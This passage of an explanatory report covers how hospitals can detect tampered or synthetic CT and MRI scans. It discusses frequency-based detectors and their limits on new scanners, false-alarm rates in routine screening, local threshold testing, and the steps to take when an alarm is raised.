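*The K-Space Signature* (Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) converts finished 3D images to frequencies. The result differs from the scanner's original k-space because a finished image normally leaves out some of the raw data. Because the method needs only the finished image, it can use scans from ordinary archives, which rarely keep raw data.

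The signature is calculated in two steps:

P = ln(1 + |F(V)|²)

KSS = P − P_average

V is the scan and F the Fourier transform, so P is the strength of each frequency on a logarithmic scale. P_average is the mean of P over the authentic training scans. Subtracting it removes the broad pattern common to all brains and leaves what is unusual about this scan, including some of the patient's own anatomy. If a frequency has twice its typical power, the signature there is about ln 2, or 0.69.

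The signatures contain information about the scanner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average signatures of two General Electric models had a similarity of 0.97, and those of two Siemens models had a similarity of 0.96. The similarity between the two manufacturers' signatures was about −0.75. A network that used the signatures correctly identified the scanner model, out of six, 66.7% of the time and the manufacturer almost 99% of the time.

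Unlike Back-in-Time Diffusion, this method trains on fakes. P_average comes only from authentic scans, but a neural network then learns from both authentic and synthetic examples to tell their signatures apart, so the detector is supervised.

Raciti and colleagues used 1,200 authentic brain scans, 200 from each of the six scanner models. The MAISI-v2 and Med-DDPM systems each supplied one set of synthetic scans, and SuperSynth supplied two. All the scans were T1-weighted images, a common type of MRI. The researchers trained the network on one synthetic set at a time. They also collected 120 authentic scans from three scanner models not in the training data.

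| Authentic training scans | Accuracy, familiar scanners | AUC, familiar scanners | Accuracy, new scanner models | AUC, new scanner models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three manufacturers | 99–100% | 100 | 97–98% | 77 |
| One manufacturer | 55–100% | 100 | 49–93% | 68–79 |

Working with frequencies helped the detector recognise new generators. The same network had an AUC of 33 on one of the SuperSynth sets when it was trained on ordinary images from MAISI-v2, compared with 100 when it used signatures.

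The detector performs much worse on new scanners than its accuracy suggests. In a test with equal numbers of authentic and synthetic scans, 97% accuracy would require an AUC of at least 94. The reported AUC was 77, so unless the figures contain an error, one kind of scan must have greatly outnumbered the other. An AUC of 77 also means that a threshold low enough to catch every synthetic scan would wrongly flag at least 23% of the authentic ones. The paper's abstract highlights an accuracy of up to 93% on new scanners, but the runs with that accuracy had AUCs of 69 and 79.

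The detector's accuracy was lowest, at 49%, when it was trained on images from Philips scanners and Med-DDPM. The same detector had an AUC of 100 on familiar scanners but an accuracy of 55%, because its threshold was wrong for generators it had not seen. A hospital could adjust the threshold, but this would not fix the low AUC on new scanners.

The synthetic scans also had signatures resembling those of Siemens scanners, with similarities of 0.67 to 0.84. Raciti and colleagues suggest that the generators had copied scanner traces from their training data. If so, a detector cannot rely on synthetic images lacking such traces.

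The fake scans in all of these tests were wholly synthetic. A small fake tumour would be harder to detect this way, because the Fourier transform spreads a local change thinly across many frequencies. Raciti and colleagues plan to work on CT and on locating forged content, but have not tested either.

### New scanners, changed settings and AI denoising

The features that these detectors measure can change without any tampering, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner, lowers the radiation dose or installs software that reduces noise.

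| Method | New scanner | Changed reconstruction or processing | AI denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT noise fingerprint (Kharboutly and colleagues) | Needs a new reference pattern | Not tested | Not tested |
| Back-in-Time Diffusion | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| K-Space Signature | AUC of 68–79 on three new models | Tested only for alignment and resampling | Not tested |

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* that anomaly detectors based on reconstruction error can be unreliable and need retraining when the normal data changes. Their paper is about finding disease, not tampering, but Back-in-Time Diffusion faces the same problem because it also judges a scan by a model's error.

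For example, halving the radiation dose of a CT scan raises its random noise by about 41%, if everything else stays the same. Back-in-Time Diffusion's score depends on how much noise the model estimates, so a switch to low-dose scans could push many authentic images over the threshold. A smoother reconstruction setting would reduce the noise and might have the opposite effect.

The best evidence on how processing affects scanner traces comes from resampling tests by Raciti and colleagues. Resampling moves an image onto a new grid of voxels, for example to align two scans. With three common methods that blend neighbouring voxels, signatures from the same scanner kept a similarity of at least 0.96. With a cruder method that copies the nearest voxel, the scanner traces disappeared, and scans from General Electric and Philips falsely appeared alike, with similarities above 0.80. An otherwise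 harmless choice of resampling method could therefore make a scanner fingerprint useless.

Raciti and colleagues made both SuperSynth sets from real patients' scans and describe one as having "resampled" geometry. If that set consists largely of real images on a new grid, the detector's near-perfect score on it would come partly from recognising ordinary processing.

AI denoising is probably the hardest case, because a neural network has legitimately changed the texture of the whole authentic scan. A detector that looks for traces of neural networks might flag every such scan. Developers could add denoised scans to the authentic training data, but the detector might then learn to accept some of the traces that reveal a generated lesion. They would have to measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate again after retraining.

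Comparing each part of a scan with the rest might help, because a new dose or denoising program affects the whole image while a forger usually changes only a small region. Mirsky and colleagues describe noiseprint, a camera method that can detect inpainting in photographs from local inconsistencies. But noise also varies within an authentic CT scan. It is usually stronger at the shoulders, where the X-rays pass through more bone, than in the middle of the chest. A detector would need to learn this normal variation for each scanner and setting before it could treat a local difference as suspicious.

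## Using a detector and acting on an alarm

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with a large share of fakes. In a hospital, nearly every scan is authentic, so most of the alarms from even a good detector could be false.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 scans a year and someone tampers with 10 of them. The hospital's detector has a detection rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Zingarini and colleagues measured this detection rate for TruFor on edits by CycleGAN. It was TruFor's worst result on a generator that it had not been trained on.

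- True alarms: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 8.9 / (8.9 + 999.9) = 0.9%

The hospital would get about 1,009 alarms a year, nearly three a day, and about 9 would be real. Staff would investigate 113 alarms for each tampered scan they found. At half an hour per alarm, the investigations would take about 500 hours a year.

The figure of 10 is an assumption. Nobody knows the real number, because there are no confirmed cases. At many hospitals it may be zero, which would make every alarm false. The table shows how much the result depends on this number.

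| Tampered scans a year | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1,000 | 0.9%, or 1 in 113 |
| 100 | 89 | 999 | 8%, or 1 in 12 |

For half the alarms to be real when 10 scans are tampered, the detector could raise only as many false alarms as true ones:

false alarm rate = 8.9 / 99,990 = 0.009%

That is about one false alarm per 11,000 authentic scans. A threshold that strict would also catch fewer tampered scans. If the detection rate fell to 50%, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.005%.

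Zingarini and colleagues chose a 1% false alarm rate because most images in real use are authentic. Their reasoning is sound, but 1% is far too high for screening every scan. Their 150 test patients are also too few to show whether a detector could reach 0.009%, because with one authentic scan per patient, a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.67%.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. *MedForge* reports that an existing detector, FakeVLM, had 50% accuracy on three outside collections because it labeled almost every image real. If it labeled every scan in the example hospital real, it would be 99.99% accurate but detect no tampering.

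### Which scans to screen

Screening fewer scans reduces the number of false alarms, but it increases the share of alarms that are real only if the chosen scans are more likely to have been tampered with. If the hospital screened 5,000 scans at random, about 1 alarm in 113 would still be real. If it chose 5,000 that included 5 of the 10 tampered scans, it would get about 4 true alarms and 50 false ones, or 1 real alarm in 12. It would miss the other five tampered scans because the detector would never check them.

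Good candidates for screening include scans that patients bring to support a claim, and scans that would lead to surgery without a biopsy. Screening these scans mainly helps to find injections. A scan with an erased tumour looks clear, so a hospital that screens only abnormal scans will miss it. To look for removals, the hospital could also screen clear scans from patients with worrying symptoms or with a known nodule that has disappeared.

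For most hospitals, starting with these groups makes more sense than screening every scan. Hospitals can screen more scans if the detector proves to have a very low false alarm rate on their own equipment.

### At the archive or in the viewer

A detector at the archive can examine each scan on arrival, before the hospital compresses it or sends copies elsewhere. Staff have only one installation to maintain, and the detector can check old scans overnight. But a check on arrival misses anything an attacker changes later, and it may not finish before a radiologist reads an urgent scan.

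A detector in the viewer examines the copy the radiologist is about to read, so it can also catch changes made after the scan arrived. But it has to work within seconds, and the hospital has to keep it updated on every workstation and home computer. Malicious software that controls the viewer could hide the alarm.

The archive is probably the better place to start, because hashes recorded when scans arrive can reveal later changes more cheaply than a detector and with far fewer false alarms. The detector should run on a separate computer that can read scans but not replace them.

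Alarms should go first to someone trained to rule out routine causes, such as a medical physicist or PACS specialist. If radiologists saw a warning on every hundredth scan, they would soon ignore the warnings, or might start to doubt real tumours. This advice is an inference from how the systems work, because the detector studies did not test them in hospital use.

### Setting the threshold on local scans

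A threshold that works on a developer's scans may not work on a hospital's, just as the K-Space Signature's threshold failed on unfamiliar generators.

A hospital can set its own threshold using only authentic scans. Suppose it can investigate 100 false alarms a year, or 0.1% of its scans. Staff run the detector on 10,000 recent scans and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Ten alarms is a small sample, so the actual number of false alarms could be from about 50 to 180 a year. Staff should examine those ten scans closely, because any that were tampered with would make the threshold too high.

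TruFor's 89% would no longer apply at this stricter threshold, and its detection rate would probably be lower.

An overall false alarm rate can hide a problem with one scanner. If 90,000 scans have a false alarm rate of 0.5% and 10,000 from a new scanner have a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%, but the new scanner causes 550 of the 1,000 false alarms. The hospital may need a separate threshold for that scanner, and should recheck all its thresholds after a change in radiation dose, reconstruction or denoising software.

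Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes much more data. By a common rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms on n authentic scans, its true rate is probably below 3/n. To show a rate below 0.009%, the hospital would need to test about 34,000 authentic scans, or four months' worth, with no false alarms.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

Excellent results from a developer do not replace a local test. Chen and Feng (2026), who helped build the *MedForge* detector, retested it on 2,000 images in *MedForge-RSI*. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% in the original study to 76.5%, and the share of authentic images it wrongly flagged rose from under 1% to 46%.

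The errors occurred on undistorted images from the part of the *MedForge* collection reserved for testing, so poor image quality or an unfamiliar hospital cannot explain the drop. Chen and Feng nevertheless attribute the errors to deployment conditions. When they resized images heavily, printed and rescanned them, or captured them from a screen, the detector flagged 78% of the authentic ones. The test used 2D images, and CT volumes are rarely printed, but scans from other hospitals may arrive compressed or resampled.

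A local test should cover at least the following:

- **Scanners:** authentic scans from every machine and common protocol, including imported scans, patients with metal implants and images that AI software has denoised
- **Generators:** edits by at least one generator that the developer did not use for training
- **Type of edit:** separate results for injections and removals

If a detector caught 48 of 50 injections and 20 of 50 removals, its overall detection rate would be 68%, which doesn't show that it missed most of the removed tumours. Small tests are also imprecise. A detector that catches 27 of 30 removals has a measured rate of 90%, but its true rate could be from about 73% to 98%.

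The supplier or a research partner can edit copies of the hospital's scans on an isolated computer, so that no altered scan enters a patient's record. The hospital should set the threshold before the test, and the training data should not include scans from any test patient. Attackers may adapt to a detector, so good test results can become outdated.

The hospital should next try the detector on live scans, with alarms going only to the project team. After a few months it will know how many alarms it gets and how long each takes to resolve.

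Updates to a detector need testing too. Chen and Feng let the detector write notes and small analysis programs based on its confirmed mistakes, without retraining the underlying model. In the best version they tested on the 2,000 images, the false alarm rate fell from 46% to 11%, but the detection rate also fell, from 99% to 86%. At 11%, the example hospital would still get about 11,000 false alarms a year.

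Each change was supposed to pass a test on separate images, but a software bug silently disabled that test for a day. Accuracy on the main test set ended at 69.5%, compared with 87.0% when the test worked, but two repeat runs with the test working reached only 76.5% and 74.5%. In another run, overall accuracy looked acceptable at 83%, but the detection rate had dropped to 72%. A hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of test scans that the supplier cannot change, and measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate after every update.

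### What to do when the detector raises an alarm

Published guidance for imaging departments is mostly about systems that have stopped working. AdvaMed's *Medical Imaging Device Cybersecurity* (2025) covers ransomware, lost connections and corrupted updates. The advice for medical physicists in *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on data that staff cannot access. The ACR/SIIM white paper's response strategies are for data breaches and ransomware, according to AuntMinnie. Hospitals have to adapt this advice for altered scans, because the systems keep working after a scan is altered.

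| Step | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the file and logs | Every alarm | Inference, based on AdvaMed's advice to allow forensic analysis |
| Check the signature or stored hash | Every alarm | Inference |
| Compare with the scanner's copy and earlier scans | If the signature or hash does not settle the question | Inference |
| Tell the clinician | Before treatment that depends on the scan, or if the copies differ suspiciously | Inference, based on advice by Siochi and colleagues to manage the effect on each patient |
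| Repeat the scan | If the result could change treatment and no safer check will do | Inference |
| Isolate the affected machine | If the evidence points to deliberate tampering | AdvaMed, for ransomware |
| Look for other affected patients | If the evidence points to deliberate tampering | Inference, based on advice by Siochi and colleagues and in Keen on cyberattacks |

To preserve the evidence, staff should save an exact copy of the flagged file where nobody can overwrite it, record its hash, and export the logs from the scanner, PACS and viewer. They should also protect the scanner's own copy from automatic deletion. Nobody should delete the flagged scan or save it again from a viewer, because saving it again could change the file.

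If the scanner's signature is valid, staff can usually close the alarm unless they suspect that the scanner's workstation or signing key was compromised. If the signature is invalid, they need to compare the scan with another copy.

Software can subtract the archived scan from the scanner's copy, voxel by voxel. If the result is zero everywhere, any tampering must have happened before the scan left the scanner or affected both copies. Small differences throughout the scan suggest compression or other processing. A difference confined to one small block is strong evidence of tampering.

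If staff suspect the scanner itself, a technician may be able to reconstruct the images from the raw X-ray measurements, which CT scanners usually keep for a short time. This does not expose the patient to more radiation. Many scanners also produce several versions of an examination, for example with thin and thick slices, and a real nodule should normally be visible in all of them.

Earlier scans help most if they come from another hospital, since an attacker may have altered the local ones too. However, a difference from an earlier scan does not by itself prove tampering.

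**Telling the clinician.** If surgery or a biopsy is imminent, the treating doctor needs to know about the alarm immediately, even if the checks are unfinished. Staff should say that the scan is under review but not suggest that the tumour is false, because in the example hospital the odds before any checks are 112 to 1 that the alarm is wrong. Emergency treatment should go ahead if the doctor judges that the patient needs it. An alarm on a scan that looks clear also matters, because someone may have erased a tumour.

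Siochi and colleagues recommend telling patients about a cyberattack because they will eventually hear about it in the news. After one unexplained alarm, it would be premature to tell a patient that someone has altered their scan. But if the alarm delays treatment or leads to another scan, the patient should know why.

**Repeating the scan.** If the example hospital repeated every flagged scan, about 1,000 people would be rescanned unnecessarily to identify 9 whose scans had been tampered with. A repeat CT is easier to justify when the alternative is surgery, or when a patient with serious symptoms has a suspiciously clear scan. Scanning only the area in question can reduce the radiation, and using ultrasound or MRI, where suitable, avoids it.

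The repeat scan should avoid the suspect equipment. If possible, staff should use another scanner, and a radiologist should read the images at its console before they cross the network. Reading at the console is workable for a short time. Siochi and colleagues describe a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network where radiologists did this after a ransomware attack in 2020.

### If someone has altered the scan

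The hospital should tell its IT and security teams immediately and isolate the machine where the change probably happened. AdvaMed suggests disabling a device's network connections in a way that still allows forensic analysis, and coordinating with clinical engineers to avoid disrupting care unnecessarily. Switching the machine off could destroy evidence that exists only in its memory.

Investigators then need a list of every scan that has passed through the machine, or that the suspect account could have changed, since the earliest sign of the intrusion. They can compare each scan with its stored hash, the scanner's copy or an early backup. Patients awaiting surgery or other risky treatment should come first. Siochi and colleagues recommend recording each patient's priority during normal work, so that staff do not have to work it out in a crisis.

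The detector is much more useful at this stage than in routine screening, because tampering is more common among the suspect scans. Suppose 2,000 scans passed through the machine and 10 had been tampered with. At the same threshold as before, the detector would raise about 9 true alarms and 20 false ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be real. It would still miss about one tampered scan, so the absence of an alarm cannot replace comparison with a clean copy.

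A radiologist should read each affected patient's authentic scan and correct the report, and the hospital should contact anyone else who received the altered scan. The hospital's lawyers can advise on which authorities to notify. AdvaMed recommends verifying backups and involving the manufacturer in the restoration before the equipment returns to use. Siochi and colleagues want medical physicists to run an end-to-end test after any change that could affect the data. To check for tampering, the physicist could scan a test object and confirm that every voxel in the viewer matches the scanner's copy.

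Hospitals should practise this response. James Whitfill told Keen that hospital staff asked about a cyberattack may say they would wait for IT to restore the network. Waiting would not help with an altered scan, because the network may never go down. A useful drill is to put an altered scan of a plastic test object through the detector under an invented name and time how long the alarm takes to reach someone who could stop an operation.
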